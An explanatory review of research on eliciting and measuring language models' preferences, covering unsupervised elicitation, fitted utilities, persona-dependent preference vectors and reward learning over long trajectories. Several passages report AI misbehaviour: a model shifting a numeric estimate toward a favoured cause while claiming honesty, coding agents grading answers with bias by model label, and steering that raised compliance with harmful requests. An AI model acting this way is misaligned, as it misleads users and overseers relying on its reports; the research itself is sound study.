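### How much of this is coherence?

In 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested simpler methods on the same datasets to find out which parts of ICM matter. On three benchmarks, showing the model a few randomly labelled examples closed 53 to 93 per cent of the accuracy gap between asking it directly and showing it many correctly labelled examples. On Alpaca, accuracy with a single randomly labelled example was within one percentage point of accuracy with correct labels. Evidently, the model had already learned something close to the panel's preferences, and the examples only needed to show what kind of question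 it was answering.

A slightly more elaborate method uses the model's answers from one round as examples in the next, and removes contradictions after each round. It closed 83 to 100 per cent of the gap without directly optimising mutual predictability, which Wen and colleagues consider the main reason for their success. This result is compatible with their view, since each new answer depends on the earlier ones, which probably makes the labels more predictable.

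The comparison also raised doubts about ICM. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to about 46 per cent. They report that other researchers had similar trouble. Without correct answers to measure accuracy against, nobody would know to stop at the peak. Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the contradiction check for TruthfulQA relies on the true answers, because it treats two claims as consistent only if their labels match when the true labels match and differ when the true labels differ. This could inflate the result on TruthfulQA, but it doesn't affect the one on Alpaca.

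With about 30,000 training examples instead of about 2,000, correct labels improved accuracy by about another 10 percentage points, while labels from the simpler methods helped much less or not at all. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that large training runs add new knowledge to a model, whereas small ones mainly bring out knowledge it already has. They did not test ICM with the larger training set.

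### Why coherence does not fix the content

Hänni's problem can be set out as an argument:

1. A search for coherence accepts any ordering that satisfies its conditions.
2. Ranking lotteries by the expected value of any quantity whatsoever satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
3. Many quantities give different orderings of the same outcomes.
4. Therefore, coherence alone can't single out the ordering that anyone intended.

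The second premise is the surprising one, but it's easy to prove. Choose any quantity that has a value for every outcome, and write $E[L]$ for its expected value in lottery $L$. Expected values are ordinary numbers, so the preferences are complete and transitive. Mixing a third lottery $N$ into both sides gives

$$E[pL + (1-p)N] - E[pM + (1-p)N] = p\,\big(E[L] - E[M]\big),$$

which has the same sign as the original difference, so independence holds. Continuity holds because some mixture of a higher and a lower value always equals a value in between.

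The agent that ranks the warehouse years by reward alone orders them D, B, A, C. This ordering is wrong on all but one pair, but it has no cycles, and the agent's choices between gambles are also coherent. For example, it is indifferent between A for certain and a gamble with a 3/8 chance of D and a 5/8 chance of C, since both have an expected reward of 10. No further question about gambles would reveal an inconsistency. An agent that ranked the years by cost alone, or by the number of letters in the manager's name, would pass the same tests.

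Adding conditions helps only if they are about what is good. Requiring more reward to be better when cost is equal, and less cost to be better when reward is equal, rules out none of the 24 orderings of these four years, because more reward always comes with more cost among them. If we also require value to be reward minus a fixed multiple of cost, seven orderings remain (leaving out ties), including the ordering by reward alone.

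*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for CCS. For any feature $h$ that is 0 for some questions and 1 for the others, setting $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$ makes both losses zero, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. The feature could be whether the answer is "Yes", but it could also be whether the question contains a comma. This proves only that such solutions exist. A simple probe may be unable to represent many of them, and training may not find them.

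In practice, training found some of them. Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, no longer did better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of them detected the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The equivalent mistake for preferences would be to find the preferences of somebody mentioned in the prompt and take them for those of the model or the owners.

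Stoehr and colleagues reply that this matters less for their method, because they mainly want accurate rankings and check them on tasks the probe hasn't seen. That is reasonable when correct rankings are available, as they are for countries and adjectives.

### Does pretraining narrow the candidates?

The best reply to the argument is that its conclusion is correct, but coherence never works alone. A search through a pretrained model is more likely to find coherent orderings based on *salient* concepts, meaning those prominent in how the model represents the text. A model trained on human writing probably represents helpfulness more prominently than the number of commas.

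A small calculation shows how this could work for ICM. Suppose the warehouse agent assumes that value is reward minus some multiple $k$ of cost, but doesn't know $k$. For each ordering, we can calculate the log-probability of each of the six verdicts given the other five. The table gives the sum of these, where numbers closer to zero are better. In one column, the agent considers every $k$ from 0 to 4 equally likely. In the other, it has learned from human writing that $k$ lies between 1.5 and 2.5.

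| Ordering | $k$ from 0 to 4 | $k$ from 1.5 to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone (D, B, A, C) | −0.11 | ruled out |
| Cost alone (C, A, B, D) | −0.85 | ruled out |
| Target (A, C, B, D) | −0.89 | −0.18 |

None of the three orderings contains a contradiction. With the vague prior, mutual predictability favours the ordering by reward alone over every other ordering, because a simple rule makes the verdicts easy to predict from each other. With the informed prior, it favours the target ordering. The difference comes entirely from the agent's prior beliefs about the exchange rate.

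Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in general terms in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under the model, which predicts each answer given the ones before it. Searching for coherent answers therefore means searching for those that are likely under the model's prior, and they say this prior supplies the missing supervision. They prove that, when some correct labels are available, favouring coherent answers under the prior closest to the source of the correct answers maximises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. They argue that a pretrained model is the best prior available in practice. When there are no labels, they offer only a conjecture about when the method works.

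Experiments give the reply some support. Burns and colleagues found that principal component analysis, which picks the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most, reached 70.1 per cent accuracy, almost as high as CCS. Principal component analysis has no consistency loss, so truth must have been prominent enough to find without one. The Alpaca results also support the reply, since one randomly labelled example was enough to bring out the preference. The poem test by Wen and colleagues shows the limit, since ICM could not find a preference for poems about the sun, which is coherent but not salient.

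The task is harder when the intended concept is salient but another is more so. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using political statements labelled separately for accuracy and political leaning. Every method's answers matched political leaning when the prompt specified it, but when the prompt specified accuracy, nearly every method's answers still matched political leaning better. Similarly, when prompted to detect sexually explicit online comments, most methods gave answers that tracked toxicity at least as closely as explicitness.

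They also added distractions to maths problems. Saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions reduced most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation usually changed it by less than 5, and changing the tense by less than 2. The more salient distraction thus seems to have reduced accuracy more, though the researchers inferred each distraction's salience partly from these results.

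These experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, and replaced ICM with a method that needs less compute and repeatedly reuses the model's own answers, so they don't prove that ICM would fail in the same way on a stronger model. But they do count against Hänni's suggestion to make preferences more salient through prompting or further training, because the prompts already named the desired feature and that often wasn't enough.

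Canavan and colleagues ran another test, which is closer to the warehouse problem because some of its questions had no correct answer. They mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to be done. An ideal method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling ones to the politics. Instead, under every unsupervised method they tried, the political claims accounted for more than 40 per cent of the variation in scores, even when the method judged the maths well. A confident score therefore wouldn't show whether an agent had learned the owners' exchange rate or merely adopted one.

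One way to guide the search is to add labels from an easier task. Canavan and colleagues trained probes with the CCS loss together with correct answers about which of two numbers is larger, but this only partly solved the problem. Such labels may help identify truth, but they don't show what a particular group of owners wants. A few judgements from the owners would be far more informative. If value is reward minus a fixed multiple of cost, learning that they prefer A to C and C to B is enough to rule out every ordering except theirs.

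## What language models' own comparisons show about their preferences

Some researchers use comparisons to find out what a language model itself prefers, because a model that has preferences might act on them. After asking the model to compare outcomes, they fit utilities to its choices and test whether those utilities predict choices they left out of the fit.

### Five hundred outcomes, twenty answers per pair

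Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes ranging from receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. The model answered each pair they asked about 20 times, ten with each outcome listed first. They estimated the chance that the model would choose an outcome over the other as the share of the 20 answers that favoured it.

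Asking the language model about all 124,750 pairs of outcomes would have been expensive, so the researchers began with a random set of pairs in which each outcome appeared twice. They fitted utilities using Thurstone's model with a separate noise level for each outcome, then added pairs of outcomes that had similar fitted utilities and had appeared in few comparisons. They repeated these steps until they had 8,965 pairs, about 7 per cent of the total. To test the fit, they drew other pairs at random and counted those in which the language model more often chose the outcome with the higher fitted utility.

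GPT-4o's utilities predicted 92 per cent of these choices. Its average confidence, meaning the share of the 20 answers that went to the more popular option, was 90 per cent. A simulated model that answered by coin flip scored 50 and 59 per cent. (Its confidence is above 50 because 20 coin flips seldom split exactly ten to ten.)

Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, were more confident, and their utilities predicted the held-out choices better. The correlation between prediction accuracy and MMLU score was 0.76. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent that coin flips would produce. Mazeika and colleagues treat the rise in confidence as a sign of completeness, but confidence is only a loose sign of it, since an agent that is indifferent between options also has complete preferences.

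As capability rose, models also came closer to maximising expected utility. For a lottery such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, the utility inferred from their choices was closer to the average of the two prizes' utilities.

All this is good evidence that one ordering summarises a model's answers to one kind of question. The held-out pairs can't show whether the ordering governs anything else the model does, because they come from the same questionnaire. Accuracy also measures only whether the scores predict which outcome won more often, and many random pairs are easy to predict, such as a kayak against an asteroid. Accuracy can be high even if the exact frequencies don't fit a single set of scores, as Chawla and colleagues found with sets of similar items.

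A model may also produce more than one ordering, depending on who the prompt says it is. In a side experiment, Mazeika and colleagues told a language model that it was a particular American politician and then asked it the same kind of question. The utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those it gave as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those it gave as Donald Trump.

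### Money now or money later

To measure patience, the researchers offered models either $1,000 immediately or another sum, from $500 to $30,000, after a delay of one to 60 months. From the choices they estimated which delayed sum was worth as much as $1,000 now. If a model needs $2,000 to wait a year, its discount factor at one year is one half. They then tested two curves for how the discount factor $D$ falls with a delay of $n$ months:

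$$D_{\text{exponential}}(n) = \gamma^n, \qquad D_{\text{hyperbolic}}(n) = \frac{1}{1 + kn}.$$

The hyperbolic curve, which also describes many people's choices, closely matched GPT-4o's answers, but the exponential curve did not. The hyperbolic curve's error was lower for more capable models, while the exponential curve's error barely changed with capability. The comparison excluded models whose choices gave no consistent curve.

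Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the larger models place considerable weight on the future. A hyperbolic curve falls more slowly than an exponential one at long delays. With $k = 0.1$, money a year away keeps 45 per cent of its value and money five years away keeps 14 per cent, while an exponential curve that agrees at one year leaves only 2 per cent at five. But a hyperbolic curve can still discount the future steeply. With $k = 1$, money a year away keeps 8 per cent of its value. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites an earlier study by Goli and Singh that found language models less patient than people.

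Hyperbolic discounting also makes a ranking depend on when someone asks for it. With $k = 0.1$, a model would take $1,000 now over $1,400 in six months, because the larger sum is worth only $875 to it today. If both payments were two years further off, it would choose the $1,400, but once the two years had passed, it would prefer the $1,000. An agent that discounted this way could approve a long plan and later prefer to abandon it, even with no new information.

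In a related test, the researchers checked whether models value events for what they lead to. In one of 20 small scenarios, Bob has a 70 per cent chance of promotion if he works hard and 20 per cent if he doesn't. More capable models gave working hard a utility that better matched the utilities of its possible results. The match was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as ones that made promotion less likely if Bob worked hard. These scenarios have only two steps, so they provide little evidence about how models value a plan with hundreds.

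### Wording, order and the missing third answer

Small changes of wording can change a model's answers, so the utilities might partly be a product of the question. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by repeating the measurement on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, relabelled the options, and placed the question after long records of software work. The new utilities correlated strongly with the original ones each time, which is good evidence that the broad ranking is stable. But when outcomes differ as much as a coffee mug and an asteroid strike, the correlation can stay high even if outcomes with similar utilities switch order. Every version also still forced a choice between two options.

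The order of the options had a clearer effect. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome was listed first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to choose. GPT-4o always picked the first option when offered $3,000 or a car, but it chose the same outcome in either order when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, and it also made the utilities better at predicting held-out choices.

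The improvement in fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because averaging would help just as much if the order effect were a simple bias that outweighed weak preferences. The car example also doesn't distinguish indifference from incomparability. That would take a small-improvement test, such as replacing $3,000 with $3,100.

A forced choice can hide that a model has no preference, or that its preference depends on the circumstances. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and accepted "equal preference" and "depends" as answers. Models gave one of these two answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time. A method that forces a choice would have recorded a winner for each of those pairs. "Depends" is a sensible answer to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, so the figures might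 be lower for concrete outcomes like a kayak and a car.

### Ten lives for one

According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o is willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Models may deny such a preference if someone asks them directly. The researchers inferred it from choices between outcomes that each consisted of some number of units of one good, in this case lives from one country. They fitted a curve for each country $X$,

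$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X,$$

and calculated which numbers of lives from two countries have equal utility. The model need never have faced a choice between ten Americans and one Japanese person.

This calculation can turn a mild preference into a very high exchange rate. If the two curves have the same slope $a$, one Japanese life is worth $e^{(b_{\text{Japan}} - b_{\text{US}})/a}$ American lives. The rate therefore depends on how strongly the model favours one country at equal numbers and how much it responds to numbers at all. For example, if it chooses the Japanese lives 64 per cent of the time at equal numbers, and every outcome has a noise level of 1, the two values of $b$ differ by 0.5. One Japanese life is then worth 1.6 American lives if $a = 1$, but 148 if $a = 0.1$. A model with $a = 0.1$ would choose to save a hundred people over ten from the same country only 56 per cent of the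 time, so the high rate would mostly reflect how little the model responds to numbers.

Mazeika and colleagues defend the method by pointing out that the logarithmic curve often fits very well, and that only a large set of comparisons reveals these biases. A close fit supports the calculation of exchange rates, and a consistent bias towards some nationalities is troubling whatever the exact rate. But a close fit doesn't show that the model would accept the trade if someone offered it. The model's denial isn't conclusive either, because the model may have learned in training that it is expected to deny such a preference.

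### Whose preferences the choices measure

The experiment with politicians suggests that a questionnaire measures the character a model is playing, or *persona*, as well as the model. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside a model when its persona changes. They had two models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B, choose which of two tasks to complete. The 6,000 tasks included maths problems, ordinary requests and harmful requests. At first the models had no persona prompt, so they answered as the usual helpful assistant.

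After fitting utilities to the choices, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict each task's utility from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. A linear probe is a weighted sum, here of the activations, and the researchers call its weights the *preference vector*. On new tasks, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the utilities in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. On topics missing from the probe's training data, the correlations were 0.83 in Gemma and 0.87 in Qwen. A similar probe on a separate model that represents the content of texts predicted the utilities less accurately, which suggests that the preference vector captures more than a task's subject.

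To test whether the vector affects choices, the researchers used *steering*: they added a multiple of the vector to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted the same amount for the other. The chance that Gemma chose a task rose from about 1 per cent with the strongest steering against it to about 99 per cent with the strongest steering towards it. A random vector of the same size had no effect. Steering in the positive direction also raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 per cent. In Qwen, none of the methods they tried changed choices by a comparable amount, although the probe's predictions were better than in Gemma. A probe that predicts choices well therefore does not necessarily identify what causes them.

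Gilg and colleagues then gave the models other personas, among them a mathematician, a strategist and an evil character. The evil persona's utilities had a slightly negative correlation with the assistant's (−0.15). When the researchers applied the vector to Gemma's activations under the evil persona, its scores had a correlation of 0.24 with that persona's utilities. This correlation is weak, accounting for only 6 per cent of the variation, but it is positive, whereas a vector that recorded only the assistant's preferences should have given a correlation of about −0.15. The vector also scored harmless tasks above harmful ones for the assistant, and harmful tasks above harmless ones for the evil persona, when applied to the activations for a finished reply. Steering with the vector controlled Gemma's choices between tasks under all six personas the researchers tried.

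The vector plausibly represents how good a task is for whichever persona is active. The personas share it only in part, because each probe's predictions were biased towards the persona it was trained on. For Qwen's ordinary assistant and a version made sadistic by further training, neither persona's probe predicted the other's utilities at all. The researchers also looked for a common set of preferences underlying the personas but found no clear sign of one.

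The verdicts therefore apply to a model in a particular role. If the warehouse agent ranks year A first by default and year D first when its instructions call it an ambitious manager, both rankings may be accurate measurements. A developer who wants to know how the agent will rank years once deployed needs to test it under the instructions it will have then.

### From choices to conduct

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, what people say they prefer, from *revealed preferences*, what their choices in practice show they prefer. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model expresses in general terms with its decisions in detailed scenarios. Mazeika and colleagues say that they mainly measure stated preferences. They also checked whether these preferences matched answers to open questions, such as which painting from a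 museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is far better than chance if there are many paintings, but the models were still answering questions rather than acting on their choices.

Stated and revealed preferences agree more closely under some methods than others. Mahajan and colleagues ranked the 16 values twice for each model, once from the abstract questions and once from its decisions in 3,000 written dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose every time, the correlation between its two rankings was about 0.2. When it could decline to choose in the abstract questions, and the researchers excluded the pairs where it declined, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Strong preferences seem to carry over to the dilemmas better than weak ones. When models could also decline in the dilemmas, many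 did so most of the time, and the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below. So few decisive answers remained that this last result is weak evidence of whether the preferences agree.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested more directly whether preferences motivate a model. They fitted utilities for seven language models over policies and over lives saved, grouped by religion, species and nationality, and these utilities predicted an average of 94 per cent of held-out choices. For an imaginary competition, the models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. The researchers told each model that if its piece won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, drawn from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Language-model judges compared the pieces without seeing the promise.

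| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won (%) |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome or low-utility outcome | 51.2 |
| Strong appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8 |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2 |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5 |

Promising a model an outcome it had ranked highly didn't reliably improve its work. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 48.7 to 53.6, so any average effect was probably small. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse on request and that the judges noticed the difference. The models may not have taken the sponsor's promise seriously, but the original choices also concerned imaginary outcomes, so this explanation would cast doubt on the utilities too. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues found a similar split earlier in 2026, with models' preferences matching their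 donation advice and refusals but having mixed or no effects on task performance.

Other experiments do find that values affect what models produce. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that favoured the good cause. In one example, the good cause would get the money if Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was below 40 million. A summary of the model's reasoning shows it starting at 54 million and revising its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while insisting that the answer was honest.

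In that experiment the researchers inferred the values from the biased answers themselves. In another test they measured preferences separately, by asking models which leisure activities they preferred and then, in a new conversation, asking them to pick one of two activities at random for a user. GPT models, Gemini and some of the Claude models more often picked the activities they preferred. In this test and the giraffe test, the model's answer selects the outcome, much as in a pairwise comparison. In Zhou and Ackerman's competition, the model could bring about the outcome only by working harder. That difference might explain why the results diverge, but in an exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues, models did put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

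In the researchers' test closest to ordinary work, coding agents graded a file of answers labelled with the names of different language models, although a single model had written them all. Claude Code gave higher marks to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o. OpenAI's agent, Codex, did the reverse on one of two datasets. Telling the agents to be fair removed Claude Code's bias but not Codex's. The test shows bias in real conduct, but it doesn't show whether pairwise choices predict conduct, because the researchers had not first measured the agents' preferences through such choices.

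None of these experiments follows a model through a task that takes days or months, so they do not show that a model's choices between described outcomes predict how it acts over a long task. An agent that ranks year A first in a questionnaire might still run the warehouse in a way that leads to year D.

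## What changes when the outcomes are long

Most methods for turning verdicts into scores come from work on short outcomes, such as two-second clips and single replies. A year in the warehouse has at least hundreds of steps, so a comparer usually judges a segment of the year or a plan for it. A developer then has to use those verdicts to rank whole years.

### What a verdict on a segment refers to

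Reward models trained on segments usually assume that the comparer judges each segment by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards collected in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, study what happens if the comparer instead judges how good the agent's choices were, given where they lead. They measure this by *regret*. When chance plays no part, the regret of a segment $\sigma$ is

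$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_{\sigma} r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big],$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest return the agent could still collect from state $s$. A segment with no mistakes has a regret of zero.

Suppose the warehouse agent could collect at most 34 units of reward between noon on Monday and the end of the week. It could spend the afternoon in two ways:

| Afternoon | Reward collected | Most it can collect afterwards | Regret |
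|---|---|---|---|
| Ship orders until the batteries are flat | 6 | 20 | 8 |
| Ship fewer orders and recharge | 4 | 30 | 0 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparer that judges by partial return chooses the first afternoon 88 per cent of the time, while one that judges by regret chooses the second 99.97 per cent of the time. In an example from Knox and colleagues, every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two segments of two steps each have a partial return of −2, but one has a regret of 0 and the other, which leads away from the goal, has a regret of 4. The partial-return model predicts that people will choose each segment half the time, which few people would do.

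Knox and colleagues report that, in earlier work, regret explained a set of human verdicts better than partial return did. It is less clear what a machine's verdicts refer to, and the wording of the question matters. Katkuri and colleagues asked their vision-language model which image showed more progress. That is closer to asking about $V^*$ than about reward or regret.

Regret and return often rank complete years the same way. If two years start from the same state, run to the end and involve no chance, regret is a constant minus the return, so the rankings match. With chance, they can differ. A well-run year in which a flood ruins the stock has a low return but no regret, because regret then measures only how far each choice fell short of the best one on average. Regret is therefore better for judging which decisions to repeat, while return is better for judging which year turned out better.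 To use regret, the comparer also has to know the best the agent could have done.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

A developer who assumes the wrong basis for the verdicts learns the wrong quantity. The *optimal advantage* of an action is

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It is zero for the best action and negative for any other, and a segment's regret is minus the sum of its advantages. If the comparer judges by regret, the usual training procedure produces an estimate of $A^*$, which the developer then uses as a reward.

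Knox and colleagues prove that this mistake does not change which policies are optimal, provided the estimate is exact. The best action always scores zero, so an agent can collect a total of at most zero from any state, and it reaches that total only by always taking a best action. The mistaken reward makes learning easier, since each step's score reflects later consequences. But it also makes the reinforcement learning unnecessary, because the agent could take the highest-scoring action in each state.

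Errors in the estimated advantages matter more when outcomes are long. Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel, which ends its task, or drive round the aisle and return to the same spot. The true advantages are 0 for delivering and −0.1 for driving round, but the learned scores are both 0.3 too high, at 0.3 and 0.2. A robot that takes the highest-scoring action delivers the parcel, but one that maximises the sum of the scores keeps driving, because each lap adds another 0.2. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't correct this error, because adding 0.3 to every step raises both segments' totals equally.

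The size of this problem depends on such loops, and it arises only if the best action's estimated advantage differs from zero in some state. Knox and colleagues conclude that treating the advantage as a reward can still work reasonably well, but that choosing the highest-scoring action is simpler and better. They apply the same idea to chatbots, which developers commonly train to maximise the score of the next reply, ignoring later turns. This is short-sighted if the score is a reward, but not if it is an advantage, which already includes the effect on later turns. This reasoning holds only if the people making the comparisons considered those later turns.

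Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, train the policy directly on regret-based verdicts. They use a form of reinforcement learning that also favours varied behaviour, in which

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

for a constant $\alpha$ and the optimal policy $\pi^*$. The loss then compares two segments by how likely the policy would be to make the choices in each. Adding a constant to every score is no longer possible, because a policy's probabilities must sum to one.

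The experiments covered six simulated robot tasks, using 64-step segments cut from 250-step attempts. The method matched earlier methods that used reinforcement learning, ran 1.6 times faster and needed a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per segment, it beat them on five of the six tasks. However, a program judged the comparisons by estimating regret with the help of a model already trained to succeed every time, and no such model exists for a task that no agent can yet do well.

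### When step rewards can express an ordering over years

A model that scores single steps and adds up the scores can represent only some orderings of histories. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies which ones, starting from preferences between lotteries over whole histories. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history $h$ has a utility $u(h)$. We can then always define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far, but this reward may depend on everything that happened before the step.

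A *Markov* reward depends only on the latest step. It exists if the preferences also satisfy a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. Putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories $A$ and $B$ must multiply the difference between their utilities by a factor that depends only on $t$:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)], \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1.$$

Bowling and colleagues state the condition as an indifference between gambles, so it does not presuppose that utilities exist. They prove that preferences satisfy all five conditions exactly when there are step rewards $r(t)$ such that

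$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h),$$

with a utility of zero for the empty history. A constant $\gamma$ below 1 gives ordinary discounting. If $\gamma$ is always 1, utility is a plain sum, as in the warehouse figures. In that case, an agent facing an even chance of two histories must not care which of them begins with a week's delay, even if it likes one much more. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) similarly finds that a plain sum is enough only if preferences satisfy an additivity axiom, and that without it the agent may need a multiplier on later rewards as well.

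It is easy to want something that violates the fifth condition. Suppose the warehouse needs one maintenance shutdown a year, in either half:

| First half | Second half | Owners' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Open | Good |
| Open | Shutdown | Good |
| Shutdown | Shutdown | Bad (lost orders) |
| Open | Open | Bad (breakdowns) |

No rewards assigned to each half-year separately can rank both good years above both bad ones. If the year begins with a shutdown, the good year is the one that stays open in the second half, so staying open then must earn more than shutting down. If the year begins open, the good year is the one with a shutdown in the second half, so shutting down then must earn more than staying open. These requirements contradict each other whatever the discount factor. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses this pattern to prove that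 some orderings over trajectories have no Markov reward.

Another example is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains why a Markov reward can't express this task. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, then going north from some squares and east from others is optimal too, because a Markov reward can't depend on which way the agent went before.

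Risk aversion can cause the same problem. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses an action worth 0 or 1. Someone who strongly dislikes variation in the total would want the agent to choose the value it didn't receive, so that the total is always 1. A reward that depends only on the latest step can't express this preference.

The usual remedy is to add memory to the state. If the warehouse's state records whether there has already been a shutdown, the reward for a second one can be lower than for the first. Bowling and colleagues note that Abel and others later solved this type of problem this way. The remedy is harder to apply to a long outcome when nobody knows which past events will matter. Recording everything is impractical, because even with only two possible actions a day, a year has about $10^{110}$ possible histories.

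A developer could also score whole years without splitting them into steps. This can express any ordering that a utility function can represent, including the one in the table, but it gives the agent no feedback until the end of the year. Neither approach helps with incomparable outcomes. As *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, writing a goal as a reward function already rules out incomparability.

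It is uncertain how often this matters in practice. Abel and colleagues generated small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't usually want random sets of policies, so these shares don't carry over to real tasks. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists, but it needs a complete description of a finite environment. And they prove that a goal may be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward function works in both.

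### When there are no upsets left

Even if step rewards can express the target ordering, long outcomes can hide how large the differences are. Suppose one trajectory is better than another by 0.1 at every step. The Bradley–Terry log-odds equal the difference in total reward, so they grow with length:

| Steps | Log-odds | Expected upsets in 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 269 |
| 24 | 2.4 | 83 |
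| 50 | 5 | 7 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.05 |

At 100 steps, the better trajectory will almost certainly win all 1,000 comparisons, whether it is better by 0.1 or 0.2 a step. We can therefore tell from the results which trajectory is better, but not by how much. For a difference of 0.1 a step, the most informative length is about 24 steps. With shorter segments, the gap is small compared with the noise, and with longer ones, the worse trajectory wins too rarely for us to measure the gap. If the difference is twice as large, the most informative length is half as long.

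This calculation assumes that the comparer's noise stays the same however long the outcomes are, which seems unlikely when the comparer is reading two years of records. If each step instead adds its own independent noise, log-odds of 1 at 10 steps grow to only about 3.2 at 100 steps, which would still produce around 40 upsets in 1,000 comparisons. The growth of the log-odds with length should therefore be measured for each comparer.

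One response is to divide each total by the number of steps and compare the averages. With a suitable multiplier, the log-odds in the example are then 1 at any length. But the division changes only the model's assumption about the comparer, so it can't recover the lost information if the comparer really gives the same verdict 1,000 times.

Averaging also understates the importance of rare events. With that multiplier, an accident worth -5 lowers the log-odds by 5 in a 10-step segment but by only 0.14 in a year of 365 steps. Under the model, the comparer would then be almost indifferent to the accident. When outcomes differ in length, averaging can also reverse their ranking by total. Ten steps worth 1 each have a higher average than 100 steps worth 0.5 each, but a lower total (10 versus 50).

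Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, avoided saturation in simulated tasks as long as 5,760 steps by scaling the true reward so that the average preference probability between trajectories was 0.9. That corresponds to log-odds of about 2.2, close to the most informative value. They could do this because a program gave the verdicts and they controlled its noise. A developer can't adjust the noise in verdicts from a person or an independent language model in the same way.

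The other response is to compare short segments and add up the learned rewards. Upsets remain common enough to measure, but small errors accumulate. The owners value A's year only one unit above C's, a difference of less than 0.003 a day. A reward model that consistently overrated C's days by 0.003 would therefore rank C above A, and comparing two afternoons would probably not reveal the error. Short segments also leave out whatever follows them, including later costs, and a segment from one half of the year can't show whether the warehouse shut down exactly once over the year.

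### Ranking forecasts

A comparer that reads two plans ranks the outcomes it expects from them. Suppose the warehouse agent knows the owners' exchange rate exactly but expects the plan for year D to have a cost of 2, when the actual cost is 7. It values D at 11 and A at 8, so it prefers D. The error is in its forecast, so teaching it more about what the owners want would not help.

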